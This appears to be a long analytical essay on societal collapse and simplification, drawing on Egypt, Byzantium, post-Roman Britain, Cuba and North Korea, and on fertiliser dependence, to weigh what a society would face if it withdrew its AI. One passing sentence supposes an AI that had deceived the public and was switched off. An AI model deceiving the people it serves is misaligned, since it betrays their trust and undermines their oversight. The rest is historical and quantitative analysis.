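Some societies survived droughts and invasions similar to those blamed for the collapse of others. According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, the Ottoman Empire faced recurrent droughts, a colder climate and numerous rebellions in the sixteenth century, yet kept its main institutions and ruled for centuries more. *Navigating polycrisis* (2023) criticises researchers for concentrating on a few famous disasters. Anyone who studies only societies that fell after a drought will tend to overestimate how dangerous droughts are.

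The geographer Karl Butzer (2012), in *Collapse, environment, and society*, examined the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom in more detail. The central government broke up soon after King Pepi II died, around 2184 BC. Low Nile floods may have caused a food crisis, but Butzer considers their role unproven, and the state had been weakening for at least 160 years. Kings had exempted more and more good farmland from tax as a favour to courtiers, provincial governors had made their posts hereditary, and an attack on the port of Byblos had cut off a profitable foreign trade. When the succession came into doubt, rival elites may have tried to profit from the crisis and then failed to contain the disorder.

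Butzer concludes that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt. In Egypt, the initial breakdown took a few decades and reunification more than a century. In his general model, bad government, civil strife, invasion or disease usually starts the collapse, and drought or soil damage makes it worse.

Most specialists now share his suspicion of simple stories. In *That Old Devil Called Collapse* (2013), Guy Middleton complained that the popular "parable of ecological collapse" misrepresents what archaeologists study. His review of the field, *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023* (2024), reported that environmental determinism had become less acceptable. The historian John Haldon and colleagues add in *Demystifying Collapse* (2020) that whether a change looks like a collapse depends partly on the outlook of those who lived through it and of the modern writer describing it.

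Anderson (2020) suggested in *Complexities of Collapse* that Middleton's book *Understanding Collapse* might better have been called "NOT Understanding Collapse", since its purpose was to demolish simplistic explanations. Anderson meant no criticism by it, but this scepticism has a drawback, because a list of ten contributing causes does little to help a government decide which one to fix. Roman similarly argues that listing causes adds little unless somebody shows how they affect one another.

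Tainter's theory tries to supply such a connection by explaining why a society becomes vulnerable to shocks it would once have survived. The early Polish state may be an example. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* (2025) describes how the Piast dynasty sold slaves for silver and transformed its home region within 50 to 70 years. It then tried to expand greatly from an inner core of only 15,000 to 30,000 people, with another 100,000 to 150,000 in the surrounding lands. The dynasty soon collapsed, and the climate evidence rules out bad weather as a cause. Wealth from outside had let the state attempt more than its population could sustain.

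Egypt fits the theory less well. Its kings gave away their tax base, which is a different problem from diminishing returns on complexity. Tainter could reply that courtiers' privileges were themselves a cost of complexity. He might be right, but if any kind of misgovernment can count as such a cost, the theory becomes difficult to test.

### A theory that is hard to refute

Unless somebody measured a society's returns on complexity beforehand, the theory fits both collapse and survival. If a government runs short of money and falls, a supporter of the theory can say that its returns had dropped too low. If it survives, the supporter can say that it had not yet reached that point, or that it found a new source of energy.

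To measure the returns on complexity, archaeologists would need a unit of complexity, and it is not clear what that would be. If a kingdom replaced 50 village headmen with ten tax inspectors and a written law code, it would have fewer but more specialised officials, and historians could reasonably disagree about whether it had become more complex. The benefits are just as hard to add up, because they include harvests, safety from raiders and religious ceremonies that people may have valued highly.

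Roman reports that Tainter doubts mathematical models can capture all this. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, replies that a field usually matures only once it has a mathematical theory. Turchin's general argument is stronger, because anyone who builds a model must at least commit to a prediction. But a model with many adjustable settings can reproduce almost any past, and Roman warns that the most detailed ones may be elaborate curve-fitting. The simulation by Schunck and colleagues shows that Tainter's mechanism could destroy a society, but not that it ever did.

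Researchers can test for fragility without measuring complexity. A system that is losing resilience tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, so the effects of one bad year last into the next. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for signs of lost resilience in the American Southwest, where tree rings give a yearly record of building activity and climate over eight centuries. A loss of resilience preceded four of the five major social transformations in that period.

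Scheffer's result is good evidence that these societies became fragile before they changed, but it doesn't show why. Falling returns on complexity could slow a society's recovery, and so could worn-out soil or a feud between villages. The result supports the part of Tainter's theory that many rival theories share.

### When people gained from the fall of a state

Steel and colleagues note that the breakup of colonial empires in the twentieth century would count as a collapse under definitions based on political simplification, although most people would celebrate it. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the much broader case that ordinary people often benefited from collapse. Kemp calls large, unequal states "Goliaths" and argues that they grew by dominating people and taking what they produced. When such a state fell, many of its subjects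 escaped its taxes and wars. As evidence, Kemp points out that Europeans grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome.

Height is a useful measure because children who eat badly or are often ill tend to grow less. But it reflects only the people who survived long enough to grow up. If a third of a population dies and the rest divide the land, the survivors' children may grow taller even though the collapse was a calamity. To show that people were better off overall, Kemp would need evidence of how many died as well as how the survivors lived.

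After Egypt's Old Kingdom, some Egyptians may well have gained from weaker kings while others starved. Wealth spread from the capital to the provinces, where the local economy and arts developed. But an inscription in the tomb of Ankhtifi, a southern governor, describes civil war, famine, mass death and cannibalism. Powerful Egyptians had reasons to dislike the upheaval in social ranks, and some later writers probably exaggerated. Butzer nevertheless takes Ankhtifi's list of disasters seriously, partly because earlier inscriptions contain nothing like it.

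Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to bring similar benefits. Like Tainter, he thinks it would probably be global and most people could no longer fall back on growing their own food. He adds that states now have nuclear weapons, so a violent breakdown could kill far more people than one fought with swords. For a society that loses AI, dependence on others for food matters most, because it would be dangerous even without a war and even if the loss harmed only one country.

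### Whether earlier crises made people hardier

If societies learn from setbacks, one that has often had to manage with less should cope better the next time. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, tested this on 154 downturns in 16 regions, covering 30,000 years. They added up the probable dates of thousands of archaeological finds to estimate how human activity rose and fell. They defined a downturn as a period when activity dropped well below the growth their model predicted.

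They calculated two scores for each downturn. Let b be the level of activity at the start, x the lowest level and e the level at the end:

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Suppose activity falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90 by the end. Resistance is then 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. A resistance of 1 would mean no fall, and a resilience of 1 would mean a full recovery.

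About a third of the downturns cut activity by more than half. In 40% of them, activity was back to at least 90% of its earlier level by the end. Populations with more frequent downturns suffered shallower falls and recovered more fully, though frequency affected the depth of the falls more than the recovery. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, so farming may have made people more vulnerable at first but hardier over time. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors passed on useful knowledge and strengthened their ties with neighbouring groups.

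The measure of frequency weakens this result. It divides each downturn's place in the region's sequence by the downturn's length. A region's fifth downturn would score 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. Shorter downturns therefore score as more frequent, and they also leave less time for activity to fall. Some of the link between frequency and resistance may come from this arithmetic rather than from anything people learned.

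A recovery in the dates also doesn't prove that the same people recovered. If newcomers settle an empty valley, their hearths and bones raise the curve again, even if the earlier inhabitants all died. The forests of the Paris Basin grew back for centuries, and a later return of farmers would look like resilience on this measure.

Even if the finding holds, it would be hard to apply to AI. The median downturn lasted 98 years, long enough for several generations to adapt. A society that had never tried living without its AI would have no such experience. Short, planned interruptions might provide some, as they did in the simulations by Park and colleagues, but the archaeological data can't show whether a weekend of practice has an effect comparable to that of a century of hardship.

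### People who cannot feed themselves

Most of the survivors in these cases grew, herded or caught their own food. A Maya farmer who stopped sending maize to a king still had a field and some seed, and knew when to plant. The Maya case is reassuring because it shows that people can survive the loss of their rulers, but that reassurance applies only if they don't depend on what they lose for food.

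Butzer's comparison of Egypt with Mesopotamia shows how much fallback capacity matters. Egypt had more of it because the Nile flooded natural basins each year, so people could farm with very little artificial irrigation, although the land supported far fewer people that way. Much of Mesopotamia depended on large canal networks, and if those failed, people had to abandon farming altogether.

The population of lower Mesopotamia peaked under the Sasanian Empire, between 226 and 637, and had fallen by as much as 95% by about 1258. That estimate comes from surveys of old settlements, which are an imperfect guide to population. The decline took about 700 years and included a partial recovery, and many people probably left to become herders instead of dying. Still, engineers didn't rebuild the irrigation system until the twentieth century. City dwellers who lost the AI that ran their water and food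 supplies would be in a similar position, but few of them could take up herding.

This largely defeats the hope that people would be better off after a collapse, at least in the short run. They might be glad to be rid of an AI that deceived them, but their first need would be food. But the objection about single causes fully applies to AI. What happened after a country switched off its AI would also depend heavily on its food stocks, whether people trusted the government and whether neighbours helped. When royal craftsmen in Egypt went on strike over unpaid rations in 1156 BC, the king's chief minister could find only half the wheat he needed. A government that had kept its granaries full might have got through the same shortage.

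The difficulty of measuring complexity matters less for an existing society than for a past one. An electricity company can test directly what its staff can do without AI, so it doesn't need to measure its own complexity.

Mesopotamia also offers a partial example of a society replacing a system that its new managers probably didn't know how to run. In the early seventh century, floods damaged the Sasanian canals, and the Arab conquest then replaced the officials in charge of them. The new rulers abandoned the old network and dug canals along more traditional lines, which watered less than half the area. Plague and war had already reduced the population, so there were fewer people to feed. The simpler system could support a powerful society again after about a century, when the region became the centre of the Abbasid Empire after 750.

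## Past societies that were forced to simplify

A country that withdrew its AI would have to simplify with its whole population still alive, unlike Mesopotamia after its plague and wars. Better precedents are societies that had to carry on after losing something they depended on. The Byzantine Empire lost its richest provinces in the seventh century, Britain lost its Roman government in the fifth, and Cuba and North Korea lost Soviet fuel and trade around 1991.

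We can compare these societies by what they lost, how fast they lost it, what people could still do for themselves, who kept order, how many people died, and how long recovery took.

### Byzantium makes its army cheaper

The Byzantine Empire was the eastern half of the Roman Empire, ruled from Constantinople. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) presents it as a rare case of successful simplification. Plague had killed between a quarter and a third of the population from 541, leaving fewer taxpayers. In the early seventh century the Persians took Syria, Palestine and Egypt. The emperor Heraclius halved pay in 616, debased the coinage and eventually won the provinces back, but the 26-year war gained the empire nothing new. Arab armies defeated the empire in 636 and took the same provinces for good. They raided Asia Minor, the empire's remaining heartland, almost every year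 for two centuries.

Roman emperors had responded to a similar crisis in the third century by enlarging the army, adding officials and raising taxes. The Byzantines had too few taxpayers left to do the same. Around 659 the government halved military pay again, to a quarter of its original level, and could not afford even that. In Tainter's account, it then gave soldiers land in return for hereditary military service. The soldiers fed themselves, so the state needed fewer officials to tax farmers and pay troops. Military commanders took over civil administration in the provinces. Cities in Asia Minor shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic.

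Tainter credits this simplification with saving the empire. The army, once its largest expense, now produced food, and soldiers fought better when defending their own fields. The empire regained Greece and the southern Balkans during the eighth century, nearly doubled in size after 840, and reached the Danube again in the early eleventh century.

The cheaper army may well have kept the Byzantine Empire alive, but it is much less clear that it made the empire strong. An Arab army besieged Constantinople for more than a year in 717–718, almost six decades after the second pay cut, and the great expansion began about 180 years after that cut. By the later ninth century the Arab caliphate was also breaking up, which would have helped the Byzantines whatever their army cost.

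Historians also disagree about whether the government handed out land at all. Only two Greek histories of the period survive, both written in the ninth century and drawing on much of the same material. The first surviving laws about soldiers' land date from the tenth century. Warren Treadgold argues that the government deliberately distributed land in the seventh century. John Haldon thinks it more likely that the state supplied its troops with food and equipment, and that soldiers acquired land gradually over generations. He also stresses how much the government kept, including a central treasury and regular taxation.

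This dispute matters because Byzantium is the main evidence that a state can simplify itself on purpose, which Schunck and colleagues assumed in their simulation hardly ever happens. In Treadgold's account, a government under siege redesigned its army, its largest institution, within a few years. In Haldon's, the government cut pay and improvised, and over generations ended up with a cheaper army that nobody had planned. A society that had just lost its AI might not have that much time to adapt.

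Nobody knows how many people died, but for many of the empire's former subjects the change of ruler was not a disaster. According to Macmillan's *From an Urban to a Rural Way of Life*, a textbook account, peasants in Syria and Egypt kept their land under Arab rule, people paid a special tax and practised their religions in peace, and the cities remained centres of government and business. Life changed more in the Balkans, where some cities disappeared as their inhabitants fled to the hills. In both regions, most people already knew how to grow food and kept doing so.

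### Britain after Rome

When Roman provincial government in Britain ended around 410, Britain lost the taxes, army pay and new coins that had kept goods moving around the province. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that people ended up worse equipped than their ancestors had been before the Romans came. In the late Iron Age, people in the south-east of Britain had used coins and wheel-made pots. During the fifth century, coins went out of everyday use and potters across most of Britain stopped using the wheel.

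Ward-Perkins blames specialisation. Under Roman rule, a farmer could buy good, cheap pots from a large workshop many miles away. Local potters could not compete, and after a few generations their villages had forgotten the craft. When the large workshops lost their markets, nobody nearby could take over. On this account, Britain's economy shrank below its pre-Roman level because the older way of making things had disappeared.

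Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025), in *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, found that one industry, metal smelting, seems to have survived. They took a core almost six metres long from an old river channel near the Roman town of Aldborough in Yorkshire. Metal particles from smelting had settled on the ground, and seasonal floods had buried them layer by layer. The team measured 56 elements in samples taken every two centimetres. They compared lead, silver and iron with titanium, which comes from natural dust, to separate industrial pollution from ordinary soil.

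Loveluck and colleagues inferred past metal production from pollution in a core and checked the method against written records, which are good from about 1100. Lead pollution fell when Henry VIII closed the monasteries and salvaged roofing lead flooded the market, and iron pollution fell around the time of the Black Death. Because the core matched these records, they trusted its broad trends for earlier centuries too. Iron production dipped only slightly in the early to mid-fifth century, then rose until the mid-sixth. It fell sharply over the next few decades, possibly because of plague, and recovered in the early seventh century. Lead smelting continued on a small scale. They conclude that the economy did not collapse totally and that "islands" of metal-producing communities survived.

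The dates are the weak point. The timeline before 1100 is uncertain because a radiocarbon date from a depth of 1.02 metres did not fit the others. The model places the early sixth century, in the middle of the supposed growth, at almost exactly that depth. The layers from the mid-fourth to the early sixth century are also only about nine centimetres thick, so the evidence for the whole fifth century comes from two or three samples. The headline of Antiquity's announcement of the study, *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left*, is stronger than the evidence supports. In the announcement, Loveluck says only that "it is possible" production expanded.

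Even with perfect dates, the core would not refute Ward-Perkins, because it records only how much metal people worked near one town. A farmer a hundred miles away may still have had trouble getting a new ploughshare. The contrast between iron and pottery is probably more useful. Aldborough had ore and coal within reach, and people who knew how to use them, so its smiths could keep working without a provincial government. A large pottery also had its clay and potters nearby, but it could not survive without distant customers who paid in coin. If that is right, an activity is more likely to outlast a loss of coordination when one community can carry it out from beginning to end. If AI were withdrawn, a waterworks with its own engineers, generators and spare parts might keep running, but a factory that depends on daily deliveries from 200 suppliers probably would not.

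Nobody has a reliable count of deaths in Britain either. Most people farmed, and local rulers gradually took over from Roman officials. Coins and wheel-made pots took two centuries or more to return.

### Cuba and North Korea lose the same supplier

Cuba and North Korea come closer to a controlled comparison. Both were communist states with mechanised farms and large urban populations, and both relied on subsidised oil from the Soviet Union, whose economy was failing. Jörg Friedrichs, a political scientist at Oxford, used them to study how countries would cope with a permanent decline in the world's oil supply. In *Peak oil futures*, a summary of that work published by Resilience, he writes that both countries lost more than half their oil supply within a couple of years.

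*Global energy crunch* (Friedrichs, 2010) gives figures for North Korea and Cuba. Russia ended its subsidised exports to North Korea in 1991, and within two years its exports there had fallen by 90%. China refused to fill the gap without payment in hard currency. The CIA estimated that Cuba's fuel imports fell by 71% between 1989 and 1993. A much more conservative American estimate is that Cuba's petroleum and electricity use fell by 20% up to 1992. Total output fell by roughly a third in each country, over about four years in Cuba and about nine in North Korea, according to Cuba's official statistics and the South Korean central bank's estimates for North Korea.

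Food became scarce in both Cuba and North Korea. Cuba had imported about half of its food, and its foreign trade shrank by 80%. *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a study of Cuban children's health, reports that the food energy available per person dropped by 40%. In North Korea, fertiliser use fell by more than 80% between 1989 and 1998, and rice and maize production fell by almost half between 1991 and 1998.

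The death tolls were very different. *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden* (Franco, Bilal and colleagues, 2013) found that Cuba's overall death rate fell by 1.7% between 1980 and 1996 and by 10.5% between 1996 and 2002. Adults in the city of Cienfuegos lost an average of 5.5 kilograms during the worst years, 1991 to 1995, when fuel was so scarce that many people walked or cycled. Deaths from diabetes and heart disease fell steeply soon afterwards. Dunning (2001) reports that infant mortality fell from about eleven to six per thousand births between 1990 and 2000.

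About 50,000 Cubans developed nerve damage in 1992 and 1993, possibly from a lack of vitamins. Tuberculosis and deaths from infectious diseases increased, and infant mortality rose for a few years before it began falling again. Adult men and the elderly bore much of the harm. Several bad years in the middle of the period may also not show up in a single trend fitted to 1980–1996. Cuba avoided a famine, but we can't conclude that the crisis killed nobody.

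North Korea had one of the worst famines of the twentieth century, and estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold. The government admits to between 225,000 and 235,000 deaths. Andrew Natsios, a former American aid official quoted in the Wilson Center's *How Did the North Korean Famine Happen?*, thinks 2.5 to 3.5 million is reasonably accurate. Goodkind and West (2001) estimated 600,000 to 1 million by combining the pattern of deaths in China's famine of 1958–61 with a survey of malnourished North Korean children. *Famine in North Korea Redux?* (Haggard and Noland, 2008) gives the same range, which is 3–5% of the population.

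*Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)* (Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012) gives a later, lower estimate, based on the censuses of 1993 and 2008. It attributes 240,000 to 420,000 deaths to the famine itself, and 600,000 to 850,000 to worsening living conditions over the whole fifteen years. The censuses are more direct evidence than a comparison with China, but they came from a government with an obvious reason to hide deaths. Several hundred thousand deaths seems the most defensible estimate, and even the government's own figure is about 1% of the population.

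### Why one country starved

Part of the explanation is technical. North Korea's farms needed diesel for tractors, electricity for irrigation pumps and large amounts of fertiliser. The fertiliser plants and power stations needed coal, which trains and trucks brought from the mines, and the railways needed electricity. So an oil shortage cut coal deliveries, which cut electricity, which slowed the trains and cut coal deliveries further. Farmers turned to oxen, but oxen ate food that people could have eaten. Families burned plant matter for heat, which left the soil poorer.

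North Korea's government launched a "Let's Eat Two Meals a Day" campaign in 1991, and a serious food crisis was approaching in 1994. Floods in August 1995 then made things worse. The Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective* names them as the immediate cause of the famine, and satellite photographs suggest that a quarter of the rice paddies were under water. The country had nothing in reserve when the floods hit, which is the kind of vulnerability that Tainter's theory describes.

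The regime's political choices determined who went hungry. It kept most of the remaining fuel for the military. Natsios says one region received no food deliveries for two and a half years. When the state cut farmers' rations while paying them very little for their crops, farmers began to hoard, and the public distribution system failed. Ration cards were valid only in a person's home town, so people who left to look for food lost their right to rations.

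The way food is distributed can determine whether a shortage becomes a famine. Cuba's food supply fell from about 2,900 kilocalories per person per day to about 1,860. If everybody gets an equal share of the smaller supply, everybody becomes thin, but a famine is unlikely. If a favoured third of the population goes on eating 2,900, the other two-thirds are left with about 1,340 each, which is far too little for adults doing manual work and is likely to produce a famine.

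Cuba seems to have come closer to sharing the hardship equally. Franco and colleagues found that both thin and heavy people in Cienfuegos lost weight. Special rations for children, pregnant women and the elderly seem to have protected them from the epidemic of nerve damage. Schools, workplaces and health services kept running throughout.

Friedrichs gives most of the credit to ordinary Cubans. Families had lived in the same neighbourhoods for generations and helped one another. About 4% of farmers had kept their own plots after the revolution, and another 11% worked in private cooperatives. These farms coped better than state farms because they used less fuel and fewer chemicals. Former farmers in the cities knew how to grow food, and by the mid-1990s Havana had hundreds of gardening clubs on vacant land. Friedrichs also mentions the mild climate, tourism, foreign aid and money sent by relatives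 abroad.

Cuba's gardens probably mattered less than their fame suggests. The country's food supply fell by 40%, which is the fall you would expect if half of its food came from abroad, those imports dropped by four-fifths, and its own farms produced as much as before. On these rough figures, gardens and small farms did not replace the missing imports, and at best they stopped home production from falling too. Cuba still did much better than North Korea, where the main harvests fell by almost half.

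Cuba's food supply had returned to its earlier level by 2002. North Korea recovered much more slowly, and in 2008 Haggard and Noland warned that people there were again dying of hunger.

Cuba also went back to depending on fuel and chemicals. As these became easier to get from the late 1990s, farmers gradually returned to industrial methods. In January 2026 the United States threatened tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba with oil. In July, *Cuba plunged into 3rd nationwide blackout in 2 weeks* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that the country produced only 40% of the fuel it needed, most public transport had stopped and officials had cancelled tens of thousands of operations. By mid-October the national grid had failed eight times that year because of ageing power stations as well as scarce fuel, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026). Riris and colleagues found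 that populations with frequent setbacks became hardier, but Cuba's experience suggests that one setback is not enough if people rebuild the same system afterwards.

### What separated the survivors

| | Byzantium | Britain | Cuba | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it lost | Its richest provinces and their taxes | Roman government, army pay and new coins | Soviet fuel, food and trade | Soviet fuel and trade |
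| How fast | Over decades | Within about a generation | Two to four years | About two years |
| What people could still do | Grow food, with soldiers perhaps farming too | Grow food, and smelt iron in some places | Farm some land with little fuel | Farm poorly without fuel and fertiliser |
| Who kept order | The emperor and the army | Local rulers | The government, with help from neighbourhoods | The government and the army |
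| Deaths | Unknown | Unknown | No famine | Probably several hundred thousand |
| Recovery | More than a century | Two centuries or more for coins and wheel-made pots | About ten years for food | Still incomplete after ten years |

Cuba and North Korea lost about the same share of their oil at about the same speed, but only North Korea had a famine, so the size and speed of the loss do not explain the difference. A strong government was not enough to prevent famine. North Korea's rulers never lost control of the country, but they used that control to protect the army and the elite.

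How well these societies coped depended more on what people could do without the input they had lost. Byzantine peasants needed nothing from Egypt to plough a field, and Cuba's small farmers needed little diesel. North Korea had industrialised its agriculture so thoroughly that almost no part of it could work without industrial inputs. In Britain, people kept the skills they still used locally and lost those they had left to distant specialists. Even a small share of work done in the old way can help. Cuba's independent farmers were a small minority, but they preserved knowledge that others could copy. A society that relied on AI might get a similar benefit from a few hospitals or water companies that still ran without it.

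The societies that survived also let people change how they worked. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* argues that technologies create ratchet effects, which make steps towards complexity hard to reverse, and that simplification is more likely to succeed when it begins with users than when it comes from above. Cuba's experience partly supports this. People planted gardens on waste ground, and the government encouraged them and legalised part of the informal economy. But the state also organised a national food ration, which neighbours could not have done and which may have saved more lives than the gardens. The best arrangement may be to let people improvise production locally while a central authority rations scarce goods.

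Outside help also mattered. Cuba earned money from tourists, and Cubans received money from relatives abroad. Food aid reached North Korea late, and the worst starvation ended only after it arrived. After a worldwide withdrawal of AI, no unaffected country would be left to send such help.

### How far four cases can be trusted

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Cuba had small farms, close neighbourhoods, fairer rationing, warm winters and rich visitors, and North Korea had none of these to the same degree. Any one of them might explain why Cuba fared better. To find out, historians would need a country with Cuba's farms and North Korea's politics, or the reverse.

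Friedrichs's explanations look better in hindsight than they are. He proposes that a country with little experience of liberal democracy is more likely to sacrifice its people to protect its elite, and that a country with little experience of individualism and mass consumption will find it easier to return to a simple, communal life. North Korea met both conditions in 1990, and Cuba largely did too, so somebody applying these rules at the time could have predicted either outcome for either country.

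The choice of cases adds another bias. Byzantium is famous because it survived when most observers would have expected it to fall. If a state had simplified in the same way and been conquered ten years later, historians would probably have treated its fall as just another defeat.

The largest difference from giving up AI is that Cuba and Byzantium lost resources but kept the people who managed them. Cuba lost fuel, but staff in its ministries, clinics and ration offices still knew how to do their jobs. Byzantium lost tax revenue but kept its treasury officials. If a country's AI had been running the ration office, withdrawing it would damage the kind of institution that shared out the shortage in Cuba. Britain lost the most coordination of the four, because it lost both its administration and its money, and it alone may have fallen below its starting point. That makes it a worrying match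 for a society losing AI, although its records are the thinnest of the four.

In another respect, a society that had to give up AI would be better off than North Korea, because it would still have fuel and working fertiliser plants. North Korea's tractor drivers knew how to do their work but could not do it without diesel. People who had lost a delivery scheduling system could start on a clumsy replacement the same day with telephones and paper, as long as enough of them knew what had to go where.

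## Measuring how far a society exceeds what people can run unaided

People with telephones and paper could replace the scheduling system for ten lorries far more easily than for ten thousand. Part of the reason is that if everybody has to consult everybody else, doubling a group more than quadruples the number of pairs who must talk. A group of n people contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a group of 6 has 15 and a group of 12 has 66.

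The archaeologist Gregory Johnson used the term "scalar stress" in a 1982 chapter, *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress*, for the strain that growing larger puts on a group. In the experiments Johnson reviewed, small groups made better decisions as they grew, but leaderless groups of more than about six agreed less and were less satisfied with their work. Managers seem to face a similar limit. The chief executives of 52 organisations around Birmingham, England, had an average of six direct subordinates, although the organisations employed from 251 to 16,500 people.

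Johnson also looked at disputes among the !Kung San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa who make decisions by consensus. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four serious disputes a year. A camp of 100 to 150 had about one every two weeks, so two and a half times as many people had roughly seven and a half times as many disputes. Johnson could predict this ratio most accurately by counting pairs of extended families instead of pairs of individuals, and concluded that stress depends on the number of units that have to agree. One ratio is too little data to establish that, especially since every unit Johnson tried predicted a ratio between 6.3 and 7.4. But it does suggest that disputes rise much faster than population.

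A society can relieve the stress by grouping people into larger units that settle their own affairs, or by putting officials in charge. Johnson gives a rough formula for how many people a hierarchy can hold:

S × C^L

Here S is the size of the smallest unit, C is the number of subordinates per manager and L is the number of levels of management. Suppose the smallest unit is a team of ten, and AI lets each manager direct 60 subordinates instead of six. Three levels, with about 3,700 managers in total, are then enough for 2.16 million people. Without the AI, the same organisation would need seven levels and about 43,000 managers, nearly twelve times as many, and would have to find them at once. Messages could also get lost or distorted at each added level. The organisation would need fewer managers if its teams were allowed to run more of their own affairs and knew how to.

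### Writing, money and the size of states

Past societies also grew by improving how they handled information. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, studied how this happened using Seshat, a databank of historical societies. Their sample covers 285 societies in 30 regions, from early farming villages to states just before industrialisation. Earlier researchers had condensed 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money.

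Shin and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of characteristics that account for most of the differences between societies. The main combination accounts for 77% of the variation and works as an overall score for size and complexity. Another accounts for only 6%. It rises when writing, texts and money develop faster than population and territory grow, and falls when the reverse happens.

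The researchers averaged this information score for societies at each level of overall complexity. The average fell until the complexity score reached about −2.5, rose until about −0.5, and then fell again. They call the lower turning point the Scale Threshold and the upper one the Information Threshold. They interpret the pattern to mean that societies first grow mainly in size, then have to handle information better before they can grow much larger. Japan's Kansai region had a complexity score of −0.57 around AD 400 and 0.20 a century later, as its rulers began to register and control commoners directly. By 600 its score was 1.64, and it had a national treasury, a law code and a script modelled on Chinese.

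The finding is weaker than the word "threshold" suggests. In the middle range, information handling improved faster than size increased, but size did not necessarily stop increasing. The Inca state, which kept records on knotted cords, passed the upper threshold with a very low information score. Larger states may also have developed writing because they could afford scribes, rather than because growth required them. Shin and colleagues call the thresholds "elastic and porous" and acknowledge that they drew their main results from inspecting graphs. They suggest that some states collapsed because their information handling never caught up with their size, but say the databank is too small to test this.

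If AI lets societies outgrow what offices, telephones and databases can manage, withdrawing it would leave them too large for those older methods. But the world supported about eight billion people in 2022, when AI did very little of that work. If the older systems still exist, they should be able to support roughly that many people again, so the danger depends on what has been added since 2022.

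### More people or more activity

An organisation can grow much faster than the population it draws on. Johnson estimates that during the formation of an early state on the Susiana Plain in Iran, the population rose by about a third while the number of people under administration more than doubled. Hunter-gatherers also have more to organise when they come together in one large camp, even though their total number stays the same.

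The danger of losing AI depends on what it has scaled up. People could survive losing any amount of extra advertising, but if AI doubles the number of people farms can feed, losing it threatens half of them.

Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser has had the second kind of effect. Plants need nitrogen, but most can't use it in the form found in air. In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn it into ammonia, which plants can use, and Carl Bosch made the process work on an industrial scale. According to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), estimates of the share of people this fertiliser feeds tend to fall between 40% and 50%. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil put it at about 40% around 2000. Our World in Data also cites a later estimate of 3.8 billion people in 2019, or roughly half of humanity.

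These figures don't measure how many people would die without fertiliser. Better seeds, irrigation and machinery raised harvests over the same period, so researchers struggle to isolate nitrogen's effect. Rich countries also feed much of their harvest to animals or turn it into fuel, and people could eat some of those crops instead.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how harvests would change if a worldwide failure of electricity grids stopped industry. The researchers divided the world's farmland into small cells and modelled how yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans varied with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. These four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat. The researchers fitted the model to 80% of the cells, checked it against the rest, and then reduced the industrial inputs to what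 would be left after the disaster.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year, using up stocks | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

In the first year, farmers would still have fuel for their machinery but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. After that, they would have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides. Some heavily industrialised regions, such as Central Europe, could lose up to 75% of their yields, while much of Africa would lose far less.

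The true losses would probably be larger. The model leaves out the supply and variety of seed, and when fertiliser is scarce, modern varieties are more prone to crop failure than traditional local ones. It also compares places that farm differently today, but a farm that has just lost its tractors may have none of the animals, tools and skills found in a village that has always ploughed with oxen. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was a fall of 60%. The model also predicts that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides, a result that Moersdorf and colleagues suspect may come from flaws in the data.

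The war on Iran has provided a much milder test. Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026) reported the fall at the end of October. Rural 21, a magazine on rural development, reports research finding that 1.78 billion people a year eat food that depends on imported fertiliser, or on imported gas used to make it, so the danger was real. Yet nitrogen prices were already returning to pre-war levels in September, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), although phosphate remained scarce. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reported that the United Nations' food agency still expected the 2026 cereal harvest to be the second largest on record. Farmers have so far coped with losing much of one region's supply, as we would expect when other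 producers are still working, but the effects may only appear in the 2027 harvest.

AI has so far raised activity much more than population. Society would depend on AI as it does on fertiliser if large numbers of people were alive whom nobody could feed or treat without it. That dependence took most of a century to develop with fertiliser, and would probably take decades with AI if it came from births alone. But the essential load can grow faster than the population, for instance if millions of people come to live with illnesses that need an AI to adjust their medicines every hour. A society can also become more dependent without any rise in the load if it loses fallback capacity, as happens immediately when a water company scraps its manual controls.

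### Comparing load, capacity and reserve

We can test how badly a society would suffer without AI by comparing its essential load with its fallback capacity, and checking whether its reserve would last until capacity caught up with the load.

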